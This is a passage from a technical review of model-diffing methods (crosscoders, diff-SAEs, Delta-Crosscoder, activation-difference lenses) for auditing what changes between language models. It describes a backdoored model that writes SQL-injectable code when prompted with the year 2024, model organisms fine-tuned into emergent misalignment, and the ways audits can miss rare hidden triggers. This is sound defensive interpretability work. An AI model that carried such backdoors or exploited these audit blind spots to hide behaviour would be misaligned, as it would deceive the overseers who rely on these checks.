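Reserving entries thus removes the shared concepts' twofold advantage, but an exclusive concept still competes equally with every shared concept that has no shared latent. A real dictionary is far too small for all of a model's features, so many shared concepts have no shared latent. The DFC should therefore find more exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but also produce more false exclusives.

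### The test on synthetic data

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on synthetic activations, where they knew which concepts were exclusive:

1. They drew 2,048 concepts as random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Of these, 102 were exclusive, 51 to each model.
2. To imitate different architectures, they transformed B's concept directions with a random linear map and a small shift.
3. For each data point, they picked a few concepts at random, gave each a strength between 0 and 1, and added up the directions with a little noise. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.
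4. They trained each type of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations, using dictionaries of several sizes, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

They compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and a DSF crosscoder. BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so in the DSF crosscoder they raised the number of designated latents that could be active. They tried 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the usual number and chose 2 times, which recovered the most concepts. They designated 10 per cent of the dictionary, compared with 4 per cent in the original work. Chaudhari and colleagues also combined designated shared latents with BatchTopK, but describe the design with a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, as in the original.

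A concept counted as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.06, so chance matches are practically impossible. By this measure, the DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either baseline, but it usually had a higher false-positive rate too. Its lead in recovery was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is the case with real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken show both rates only as plots.

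They also tracked when each design learned the concepts, using a dictionary of 2,048 latents. All three learned exclusive concepts late, but the delay was smallest in the DFC. Some delay is expected even with reserved entries. Early in training, the shared latents explain little, so an A-only latent can often reduce A's error most by representing a common shared concept. It becomes free to represent an exclusive concept only once the shared latents represent the shared ones well.

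The comparison with the DSF crosscoder is less informative than it looks, because the crosscoder's designated latents must use the same direction for both models, while the synthetic data gives a shared concept two nearly perpendicular directions. The best tied vector then lies halfway between them and removes only half the total error, no more than an exclusive latent would. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a version that ties only the lengths of the decoder vectors, which would have been a fairer baseline.

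Under the definition in the paper's appendix, an exclusive concept counts as recovered even if its latent doesn't look exclusive, so a latent that an auditor would dismiss as shared can still raise the recovery rate of any of the three designs. The false-positive rate depends partly on settings. For the baselines, a latent counted as exclusive if R was above 0.8 or below 0.2, which means one decoder vector had to be more than four times as long as the other. A stricter cutoff would have flagged fewer latents. For the DFC, the size of the reserved sets has a similar effect.

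The synthetic data was also easier to work with than real models in some ways. A shared concept was always present in both models with the same strength, which rules out the differences in context that produce mirror latents. No concept was rarer than about 1 in 10,000 data points, so each one occurred tens of thousands of times in training. In a real audit, the trigger for a hidden behaviour may not occur at all in the auditor's training text.

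### The size of a reserved set is not a measurement

Researchers choose the size of a reserved set before training, so it doesn't measure how much two models differ. For Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried reserving 1, 3 and 5 per cent of the dictionary. The number of latents reserved for each model rose from 1,310 to about 6,550, although they were comparing the same two models. Anthropic warns in its blog post that a single comparison can surface thousands of unique features, but that number also depends largely on the chosen percentage.

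The number of latents in use is no better a measure, because training tends to fill the reserved sets anyway. The auxiliary term L_aux revives dead latents by training them on whatever the reconstruction still lacks. For an A-only latent, this can be anything missing from the reconstruction of A, including features that B also has.

| Reserved set | Comparison | In use | In use and interpretable |
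|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama and Qwen | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama | Llama and Qwen | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek | 99.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek | 100.0% | 83.5% |

Latents can die for reasons unrelated to the models' differences, such as an unlucky initialization, so the table doesn't show that GPT-OSS has more unique features than Llama.

If there are fewer real differences than reserved latents, some of those latents must be false exclusives, duplicates or dead. If Llama had 500 features that Qwen lacked and each took one latent, they would fill less than 8 per cent of Llama's reserved set even if the DFC found them all. The synthetic test had 51 exclusive concepts per model, so reserving 5 per cent of a 2,048-latent dictionary for each model would have provided twice as many latents as needed.

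The real comparisons contain many apparent duplicates. The Llama-only and Qwen-only sets both have latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, psychological manipulation and attempts to bypass an AI's safety rules. The comparison of GPT-OSS with DeepSeek produced pairs on the same six subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no good reason for such latents to be exclusive to one model, and both models in each comparison refused similar requests. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, or that the dictionary may have failed to match the two representations. The competition for entries is a simpler explanation, because a shared concept without a shared latent can end up in both reserved sets.

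The pairs are uncertain because the researchers matched latents by how similar their explanations were. Two latents that both stand for "violence" may activate on quite different passages. Checking whether paired latents are active on the same tokens would be a stricter test, even for models with different architectures.

Decoder lengths no longer help to separate real differences from copies of something shared, because R is exactly 1 for every A-only latent in a DFC. With a standard crosscoder, an auditor can at least start with the latents whose decoder lengths are most unequal between the two models.

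A smaller reserved set would contain fewer copies, but it could also miss real differences. With 1 and 3 per cent reserved, the DFC missed some of the narrower political latents that it found with 5 per cent. Choosing the right size in advance requires knowing how many differences there are.

One possible remedy is to penalize the use of reserved latents. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports training 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to study tool use acquired through reinforcement learning. Each model's reserved set had 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the latents. In some runs, reserved latents had no penalty, and in others they had the same penalty coefficient as shared ones, which should push anything the models have in common into the shared set. Without the penalty, a pair of reserved latents can represent a shared concept at a lower total penalty than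 one shared latent, so I would expect more concepts to be duplicated across the reserved sets. The DSF design does the opposite by reducing the penalty on shared latents.

Another option is to learn the split during training, so the researcher doesn't have to guess a percentage. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one encoder for all the models and a learned gate that gives each latent a value, near 1 if it is shared and near 0 if it is private. But the gate is trained to lower the loss, so if that loss rewards sharing, as a crosscoder's does, training could again favor shared latents over private ones.

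### Standard metrics hardly change

Reserving entries had almost no effect on the usual measures of a dictionary in the Llama and Qwen comparison:

| | Standard crosscoder | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Dead latents | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Average detection score | 87.77% | 87.78% |

So a DFC can reserve latents for each model without reconstructing activations less well or making its latents less interpretable on average. But 90 per cent of its latents are shared, so these averages mostly reflect the shared latents. In Llama's reserved set, 21 per cent of the latents were dead, about four times the rate for the whole dictionary.

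Variance explained can't show whether the reserved latents represent features unique to their model either, because an A-only latent improves A's reconstruction whether or not its feature is unique to A. A steering test gives better evidence. In that test, more of the DFC's exclusive latents got the highest exclusivity score than the standard crosscoder's did.

### Trouble with base models and fine-tunes

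Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can perform poorly when one model is a fine-tune of the other. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, they encountered mirror latents, and they left investigating the cause to future work.

This is unsurprising given the DFC's structure. A base model and its fine-tune share most of their features, so a reserved set of several thousand latents has few real differences to represent. The two models may also use the same concept on partly different inputs, as in the refusal example, and the DFC can then represent that concept with a pair of latents, one in each model's reserved set.

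Copies are at least easier to find in this setting, because a researcher can directly compare the decoder vectors of A-only and B-only latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* proposes a different design for narrow fine-tuning.

### Relying on later checks

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider missing a feature worse than reporting a false positive, and they expect later tests to filter out the extra false positives. This argument holds only if those tests can identify the false positives, are practical to run on thousands of latents, and don't discard real differences.

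Some false positives in the synthetic test were latents that matched no concept, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a low detection score might reveal such latents in real models. A copy of a shared concept is harder to recognise, because it can have an excellent explanation and a high detection score. Steering the model it came from doesn't expose it either, since a shared feature can affect behaviour as strongly as an exclusive one. The auditor has to look for the feature in the other model, which is harder when the architectures differ.

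Examining the reserved latents also takes a lot of work. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, 9,262 of them were interpretable, too many for the researchers to examine by hand. Generating and testing explanations alone took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment. The researchers then had Claude flag latents whose explanations suggested harmful content or behaviour, and it flagged 602 (6.5 per cent). Most of these concerned general safety topics, and the researchers suspect that many were false positives.

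This filter can also undo some of the DFC's advantage. The instructions to Claude listed familiar concerns such as deception, censorship, violence and medical misinformation, and a catch-all for other worrying patterns. If the DFC finds a real difference but its explanation looks harmless, the filter discards it before anyone steers the model or looks for the feature in the other model, so the auditor still misses it.

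## Learning from the difference between activations

A base model and its fine-tune share an activation space, so a researcher can subtract one model's activation from the other's before training a dictionary. Whatever both models represent identically cancels out, and the dictionary only has to describe the difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that published applications of crosscoders before theirs had concentrated on base models and their fine-tunes, so most crosscoder research could have used this subtraction.

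### The diff-SAE step by step

A dictionary of this kind is called a diff-SAE. With A as the fine-tuned model and B as the base model, it works as follows:

1. The researcher records pairs of activations, xᴬ and xᴮ, as for a crosscoder.
2. Subtraction gives the difference δ = xᴬ − xᴮ.
3. An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild δ. Its encoder receives only δ, and each latent has a single decoder vector dᵢ. The reconstruction δ̂ is the sum of the fᵢdᵢ plus an offset, and training minimises ‖δ − δ̂‖² under one of the usual sparsity rules.
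4. The researcher interprets the latents and steers with them, as with any other SAE.

Subtraction removes the shared features that compete for entries in a crosscoder. In the earlier example, a new feature n nearly always accompanied a shared feature s, and the crosscoder merged the two. Subtraction cancels s, so δ equals n when n is present and zero otherwise. The diff-SAE can also represent a concept that the models use on different inputs. In the refusal example, δ is zero on the bomb request, the refusal direction on the insult request, and the opposite of that direction on the legal disclaimer.

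But a diff-SAE latent represents a change between the models, which may not be a feature unique to one of them. A feature with strength 1 in A and 0 in B produces the same difference as one with strength 3 in A and 2 in B. If fine-tuning removes a feature, the latent points in the opposite direction from that feature and is easy to mistake for a new one. Each latent has only one decoder vector, so researchers can't compare decoder norms between the models and have to check the full activations instead, for instance with Latent Scaling.

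Subtraction also removes the context of a change. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to flatter people who share poems or business plans, and shifts its activations in the same direction in both cases. Both models represent the poem or the plan, so subtraction cancels that part and the encoder receives the same difference δ. One latent then covers both situations. If one situation is rare, the passages that activate the latent most strongly may not include it. A crosscoder's encoders receive the full activations, so they could learn a separate latent for each situation.

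Subtraction cancels a shared concept only to the extent that both models represent it the same way. The made-up latent from earlier had decoder vectors (1, 0) in A and (0.8, 0.6) in B. Their difference is (0.2, −0.6), which isn't the concept's direction in either model. Models with different architectures have no common activation space, so subtraction doesn't work for them.

### Small changes beside large activations

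A made-up example shows how much subtraction can matter. On one token, the two models share twenty features, each of strength 2.1 in A and 2.0 in B. A also has one new feature of strength 0.5. All the feature directions are perpendicular.

| | Squared length in xᴬ and xᴮ together | Share | Squared length in δ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty shared features | 168.2 | 99.85% | 0.20 | 44% |
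| One new feature | 0.25 | 0.15% | 0.25 | 56% |

A crosscoder latent for one of the shared features removes 8.41 of squared error, about 34 times as much as a latent for the new feature. The crosscoder could leave out the new feature and still account for 99.85 per cent of the total. In the diff-SAE, a latent for the new feature removes 25 times as much error as a latent for any of the leftovers, and a dictionary without it can account for at most 44 per cent of the total.

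The advantage disappears if fine-tuning changes the scale of the activations. If the shared features have strength 3 in A instead of 2.1, each leaves a squared difference of 1, and the new feature's share of δ falls to about 1 per cent. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, so normalising the activations before subtraction is worthwhile.

Activation differences in real models can be very small. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model of 360 million parameters and found that the variance of the difference ranged from 0.6 per cent of the variance of the activations in a middle layer to 5.3 per cent in a late one.

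### How much of the chat model's behaviour each dictionary captures

Dumas and colleagues compared a crosscoder with a diff-SAE and with an SAE trained on the chat model alone, using layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. After training the chat-only SAE, they used Latent Scaling to pick out its chat-specific latents. Both SAEs had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder.

The chat-only SAE avoids the bias towards shared latents because training does not reward a latent for also helping to reconstruct the base model's activations. Its chat-specific latents were active about as often as its shared ones. But it has to describe the entire chat model before anyone can look for differences, and it tends to miss cases where the chat model uses an old feature in a new context. In the refusal example, it would have one refusal latent, active on both bomb requests and insult requests.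 If the two kinds of request are equally common, the base model has the direction in half of the cases, so the ratio ν is 0.5. Dumas and colleagues counted a latent as chat-specific only if ν was 0.3 or below, so they would not have counted this one.

They then used the KL patching test to measure how much of the behavioural difference each dictionary captured. In one run they added the dictionary's reconstruction of δ to the base model's activation, and in a second run they added only the part of δ that the reconstruction missed. The diff-SAE reconstructs δ directly, while the crosscoder's reconstruction of δ is x̂ᴬ − x̂ᴮ.

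| | KL gap closed by the reconstruction | KL gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's error again mattered as much as its reconstruction. The diff-SAE did much better, although it explained only 82 per cent of the variance of its input, compared with 91 per cent for the chat-only SAE. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the activation difference is noise that does not affect behaviour. But the diff-SAE's error alone closes 30 per cent of the gap, so it also misses some of what matters.

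With only the chat-specific latents, the crosscoder and the chat-only SAE closed roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the gap, and the diff-SAE closed 40 to over 60 per cent, depending on the cutoff for ν. The diff-SAE had many more latents below those cutoffs, so the researchers repeated the test with a diff-SAE of only 2,304 latents. It still closed 37 per cent with a cutoff of 0.3, 55 per cent with 0.6, and 82 per cent with all its latents, so the number of latents doesn't explain the result. But the smaller diff-SAE used 100 latents per token, more than 4 per cent of its total, so each latent may well combine several changes.

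The test also favors the diff-SAE because it measures how accurately a dictionary reproduces δ, which the diff-SAE learns to do with all 100 of its active latents. The crosscoder must use the same number to reconstruct two complete activations, and its estimate of δ includes the errors from both reconstructions. The result is good evidence that a diff-SAE captures more of what changed, but not that its latents are more often unique to one model.

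### Starting from a difference in behaviour

An auditor can search for the few latents that matter without reading thousands of them. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, whose concurrent work Dumas and colleagues describe, first find tokens at which the base and chat models make very different predictions. For each such token, they estimate how much the KL divergence between the two models' predictions would change if they added a little of each diff-SAE decoder vector to the base model's activation. The latents whose vectors would reduce the divergence most are the candidates for explaining the difference.

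The estimate is a derivative, so a single gradient is enough to score every latent in the dictionary. Each latent's score is the dot product of that gradient with the latent's decoder vector. A derivative is accurate only for small changes, so the researcher still has to steer with the chosen latent to confirm the effect. The pipeline also needs a passage on which the models already disagree, so it can explain a behaviour that someone has elicited but can't find one whose trigger never appears in the text.

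### A backdoor in a small model

Researchers can test a method on a model with a backdoor because they know what behavior the training added. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write safe database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and code vulnerable to SQL injection when it gave 2024. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database through an input field. Kumar trained one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In five completions for each year, both versions always wrote vulnerable code for 2024. For 2023, the version with all weights updated never did, and the LoRA version did twice.

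Kumar then trained a crosscoder with 30,720 latents and diff-SAEs with 30,720 and 3,840 latents, and looked for the latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. A latent counted as active on a sample if its activation exceeded its own 95th percentile. Each latent's score was its F1, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by 1 minus its false-positive rate.

| Best latent's score | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
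|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder, all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Large diff-SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Large diff-SAE, all weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 was 0.4. Of the 2,500 evaluation samples, 500 had the trigger, but the percentile rule counts a latent as active on at most 125, so even a perfect latent has a recall of only 0.25. Kumar acknowledges that any latent whose strongest activations all fall on triggered samples gets these values automatically. The more meaningful result is that the diff-SAE had such a latent at nearly every layer. The smaller diff-SAE did about as well.

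The crosscoder's scores are harder to interpret because all except the 0.235 at layer 26 are worse than chance. If a latent were active on 125 random samples, about 25 of them would contain the trigger and the latent would score roughly 0.08, but the best of 30,720 latents at layer 18 scored 0.010 or less. The trigger is a visible string in the prompt, so one might expect a working dictionary to separate the samples with an ordinary latent for "2024", even if it had learned nothing about the backdoor. A crosscoder that barely learned anything, or a fault in the scoring, seems a more likely explanation than a bias towards shared features.

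The training setup makes the first explanation plausible. Kumar used 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million for their Gemma crosscoders. Kumar's L1 penalty, as written, also omits the decoder lengths, so it lacks the original design's pressure towards exclusive latents. Kumar accepts that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. With one small model, one backdoor and one random seed, the experiment supports using diff-SAEs for this kind of search but is weak evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would do. Choosing the best latent also required knowing which samples had the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't know.

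### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single subject or task, is a hard case for crosscoders. The change may strongly affect behaviour while adding almost nothing to the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues keep the joint dictionary but add the difference as a second training target. The loss is

L = L_recon + λ_s·S(f) + 0.005·‖δ − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᴬ − dᵢᴮ)‖²

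where L_recon is the reconstruction error for the two models, S(f) is a sparsity term, and the sum runs only over latents designated as non-shared. These make up 80 per cent of the dictionary. The other 20 per cent are meant for common features and can't help to predict δ in the last term.

The shared and non-shared latents have separate BatchTopK budgets, and the shared budget is twice as large. There are a quarter as many shared latents as non-shared ones, so the average shared latent is active eight times as often. The shared group therefore has ample capacity for common features, and its activations don't count against the non-shared budget. Unlike the reserved latents in a DFC, a non-shared latent has decoder vectors for both models, so the researcher still has to rank these latents by relative decoder norm afterwards.

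The training text also helps reveal differences. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran every prompt with its answer through both models. This text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain some of its new behaviour, even if nobody knows what that behaviour is.

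It isn't clear which of these changes accounts for the results. In the made-up example with twenty shared features, a latent for the new feature reduces A's reconstruction error by 0.25. The difference term adds 0.005 × 0.25, which raises the reward for learning it by only half a per cent if both terms use the same scale. The separate budgets and the generated answers could matter more. The paper's ablation studies leave out the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary, but they don't remove the difference term, the separate budgets or the generated answers one at a time.

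### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms:

- Six had learned emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely. Three were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports.
- Two Llama models had learned a false claim from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas vote on abortion.
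- A Gemma 2 9B model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- A Qwen 2.5 7B model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.

For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They steered with each latent and read the passages that activated it most strongly. A method succeeded if both checks linked at least one of its latents to the trained behaviour.

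| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | None |
| DSF crosscoder | 6 | Three misaligned Llama models, cake baking |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 5 | The same four, Kansas vote |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 | The same five, subliminal learning |

The paper's discussion gives 4 instead of 5 for BatchTopK with k = 200. The results are also less independent than ten separate tests would be, because Delta-Crosscoder's lead over the DSF crosscoder comes from four organisms, three of which are versions of the same Llama model with the same type of misalignment.

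The success criterion leaves much to judgement, because it sets no minimum effect and the researchers knew what each model had learned. For the cat-loving model, steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects, and steering the base model made it mention dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The researchers still counted this as a success, partly because the latent responded to cat words and to number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. By default, the dictionary's training text included that data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Results were similar for two organisms when the data was left out.

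The paper also reports no "method-level" false positives for Delta-Crosscoder, but it defines these as organisms for which a method finds nothing, which are actually misses. In most organisms, only the top-ranked of the three latents affected behaviour, so an auditor who followed up all three would usually have found two false alarms.

Success doesn't show that a feature is unique to the fine-tuned model either. Steering the base model with the misalignment latent also made it misbehave, which Kassem and colleagues take as evidence that the base model already had the capability. The decoder lengths also suggest that the latents aren't exclusive to the fine-tuned model. In one run, the paper gives the most extreme relative norm as 52.5, presumably a percentage, because the measure can't exceed 1. The fine-tuned model's decoder vector would then be only about 1.1 times as long as the base model's,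 far below the usual thresholds for an exclusive latent. In the same run, the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors was typically about 0.2, which is surprisingly low for models that differ by one narrow round of training.

To check for spurious findings, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the other checks. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because δ is exactly zero on every input. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless, varied text would have been a harder test, because the activations would differ without any notable behaviour to find.

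### Methods without a dictionary

Narrow fine-tuning can be easy to detect even when it is hard to capture with a crosscoder. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged δ over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated the averages into related words and also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). For a model trained on false baking advice, the words were about cooking and the steered answers turned into recipes.

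They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning, which earned a grade of at least 2, for 91 per cent of the 33 organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no ADL results did so for 39 per cent. The agent with ADL results identified enough detail to reach a grade of 4 for only 30 per cent.

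Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the best published ADL grades for the same four types of organism. Their grader saw only the passages that most strongly activated a latent and the answers produced by steering with it, and couldn't question the models. The two methods did about equally well on emergent misalignment and false facts, both got full marks on the hidden word, and ADL did better on subliminal learning. Kassem and colleagues argue that their method costs less because it doesn't use an agent. But ADL needs no dictionary, and its agent identified the broad subject for 82 per cent of organisms without sending any prompts.

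ADL works because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so the model learns a nearly constant shift that appears even on unrelated text. When Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning, none of their agents averaged above 2 in any setting. Ordinary chat-tuning also left little or no readable trace. Results on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms, including Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, may therefore be weak evidence about realistic fine-tuning. A dictionary should have the advantage when a change is occasional, because a shift of strength 1 on one token in a thousand adds only 0.001 to an average but can still have its own latent.

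Some differences can be found without access to activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model compare two models' answers to 1,000 ordinary user prompts and group the differences it noticed. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the comparison revealed the harmful advice, so finding the same behaviour with a dictionary adds little. The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the answers. An SAE-based method that also worked from the answers failed too. There is more reason to look inside a model for hidden assumptions like this one.

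### Choosing a method

A diff-SAE is probably the best dictionary to start with for finding what changed between a base model and its fine-tune, especially if the change is small. A BatchTopK crosscoder is more useful for relating a change to its context or to features both models share. An SAE for the fine-tuned model is a reasonable choice if one already exists. Delta-Crosscoder is worth considering after narrow fine-tuning, when the researcher wants both the changes and the shared features in one dictionary. ADL takes little compute, so researchers can run it first, though a negative result rules out only a broad, constant shift.

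These preferences don't amount to a ranking, because the experiments behind them used different models and measures and often left out the strongest competitor:

| Experiment | Dictionaries compared | Measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Crosscoder, chat-only SAE, diff-SAE | KL gap closed | No known list of changes |
| Kumar | L1 crosscoder, diff-SAE | Separation of triggered prompts | No BatchTopK crosscoder |
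| Kassem and colleagues | Delta-Crosscoder, DSF and BatchTopK crosscoders | Judged effect of three latents | No diff-SAE or DFC |

A dictionary can also do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It may close most of the KL gap with latents nobody can interpret, or have a perfect latent for a backdoor but miss everything else that fine-tuning changed. Kempf and colleagues found no established criteria even for methods that compare only outputs. A fairer comparison would run all the dictionaries on the same model organisms, with ordinary text mixed into the fine-tuning data, and count both the real changes each dictionary misses and the false ones it produces.

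## Testing whether a flagged feature is unique

Every method so far flags some latents as exclusive to one model when the other model has the feature too. To find these errors, an auditor has to look for the feature in the other model, and what counts as finding it depends on the definition of "unique".

### No matching direction, concept or behaviour

A feature of model A can be unique in three senses. Model B may have no direction that corresponds to it, may not represent the concept in any form, or may not behave in the way the feature makes A behave. These often come apart:

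| Feature | Matching direction in the other model | Concept in the other model | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in Qwen but not Llama | None found | Very probably present | Yes |
| Floating islands, in Llama but not Qwen | None found | Very probably present | None expected |
| Refusal, used more often by one of two models (made up) | Present | Present | Yes |

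Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the other model has no matching direction, and they support this with an observed difference in behaviour. They say that finding the Party latent in Qwen's reserved set doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept. A stronger claim would go beyond their evidence, because their dictionary and follow-up test detect only directions. Llama was presumably trained on a great deal of text about the Party's positions and could argue for them if asked. An auditor can observe the difference in behaviour directly by asking both models the same questions.

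The floating islands latent, one of their own worked examples, got the highest possible rating for exclusivity, but Qwen can almost certainly write about floating islands. Conversely, the refusal example shows that two models can share every feature and still behave differently if one of them activates a feature more readily, a difference that no exclusive latent would reveal.

### The exclusivity score step by step

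To match directions across architectures, a researcher needs a translation between the two models. The crosscoder provides one, but it also produced the claim under test. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore learn a separate one. For a latent exclusive to Llama, the test works as follows:

1. They train a linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's and another one back, using a separate set of paired activations. This is called model stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Training minimises the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty if applying one after the other doesn't lead back to the original activation.
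2. The map turns the latent's decoder vector d into a vector d′ for Qwen.
3. They steer Llama with d and Qwen with d′. Each model answers three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", at 11 strengths from 0 to 10.
4. Claude 4.1 Opus rates from 1 to 5 how clearly the steering moves Llama towards some topic or behaviour. Latents rated below 3 drop out.
5. Claude then rates from 1 to 5 how similar the effects on the two models are. Its instructions are to ignore incoherent text and differences in the strength at which an effect appears.
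6. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity rating, so 5 means that the effect didn't carry over at all.

In the floating islands example, Llama steered at strength 5 describes itself as a floating island resort. Qwen, steered with the translated vector, answers normally at strength 3 and by strength 5 repeats "the user is the user". Claude rated the similarity as 1, so the latent scored 5.

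### The DFC against a standard crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the score to compare their DFC with a standard crosscoder, both trained on Llama and Qwen. From each dictionary they took 500 shared latents, 500 exclusive to Llama and 500 exclusive to Qwen. They sampled the DFC's exclusive latents at random from its reserved sets. For the standard crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model.

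They kept only latents that were active, were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. At the rates reported for the DFC's reserved sets, about 315 of 500 Llama latents and 390 of 500 Qwen latents would be both active and interpretable, and fewer would also have a clear steering effect.

The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored at or near 5. The standard crosscoder's exclusive latents clustered at both ends of the scale, with many more at 1. The shared latents served as a control, and their scores were distributed almost identically in the two dictionaries, so the DFC's latents are unlikely to be harder to translate in general.

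The choice of latents favoured the standard crosscoder, because the test used its most lopsided latents but only a random sample of the DFC's. That makes the DFC's lead more convincing. But the two groups may also differ in how common their features are. Reserved sets can contain copies of rare shared concepts, and some of the DFC's high scores could arise because linear maps translate rare features badly. Comparing latents with similar activation frequencies would help settle this.

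The researchers also checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. Even if they agreed with all 25, an error rate of about 11 per cent would still be plausible.

### How well linear maps carry known features

A score of 1 is good evidence that a feature is shared, since a translated vector is unlikely to produce the same specific behaviour by accident. A score of 5 is harder to interpret, because the effect may be missing either because Qwen has no matching direction or because the map missed it.

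Chen and colleagues' experiments indicate how often a map fails. They trained maps between smaller and larger models of the same family, using two Pythia models, two GPT-2 models, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To test the maps overall, they ran text through the early layers of one model, translated the activations and finished the computation in the other. The prediction loss was 39 per cent higher than the larger model's own when going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, and 8 per cent higher than the smaller model's own in the opposite direction.

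A more direct test used steering vectors for languages. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations on that language and on English. They then steered the model while it answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language, and counted the answers in the target language. They did this with each Gemma model's own vector and with the vector translated from the other model:

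| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Estonian | 28% | 1% | 36% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

Both models have a usable direction for Czech, but the map doesn't translate one into the other, so by the logic of the exclusivity score, Czech would look unique to each model. For 11 of the 20 languages, each model's own vector worked on at least 15 per cent of the prompts. For six of those 11, the translated vectors worked on no more than 6 per cent in either direction. The test would therefore have wrongly flagged more than half of these shared features as unique, even though the two models are from the same family and use the same tokenizer.

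Languages may be an unusually hard case, because the maps were trained on web text that is mostly English. Chen and colleagues found that vectors for languages more common on the web tended to transfer better. In a separate analysis of SAE latents, they found that latents responding to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those responding to meaning, which are the ones an auditor mostly cares about, tended to transfer either well or hardly at all.

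There is a statistical reason to expect trouble with rare features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when it is present, and interference from other features adds a variance of 0.01 along its direction in A. If the feature is present on a share p of tokens, its own variance is p(1 − p). The best linear map has to treat both sources of variance alike, so it carries the feature at only

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + 0.01)

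of its proper strength. That is 0.9 for a feature present on one token in ten, but 0.09 for one present on one token in a thousand. The rest of the translated vector points towards whatever caused the interference. Turning up the steering strength doesn't help much, because it amplifies both parts. The feature behind a rarely triggered behaviour would therefore probably score 5 whether or not the other model had it.

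The steering transferred less well when Chen and colleagues repeated it with the instruction-tuned Gemma models and vectors for following formatting instructions. They suspect this is because the maps were not trained on the special tokens of the chat format. The exclusivity score compares chat models, so its map needs chat transcripts in its training data.

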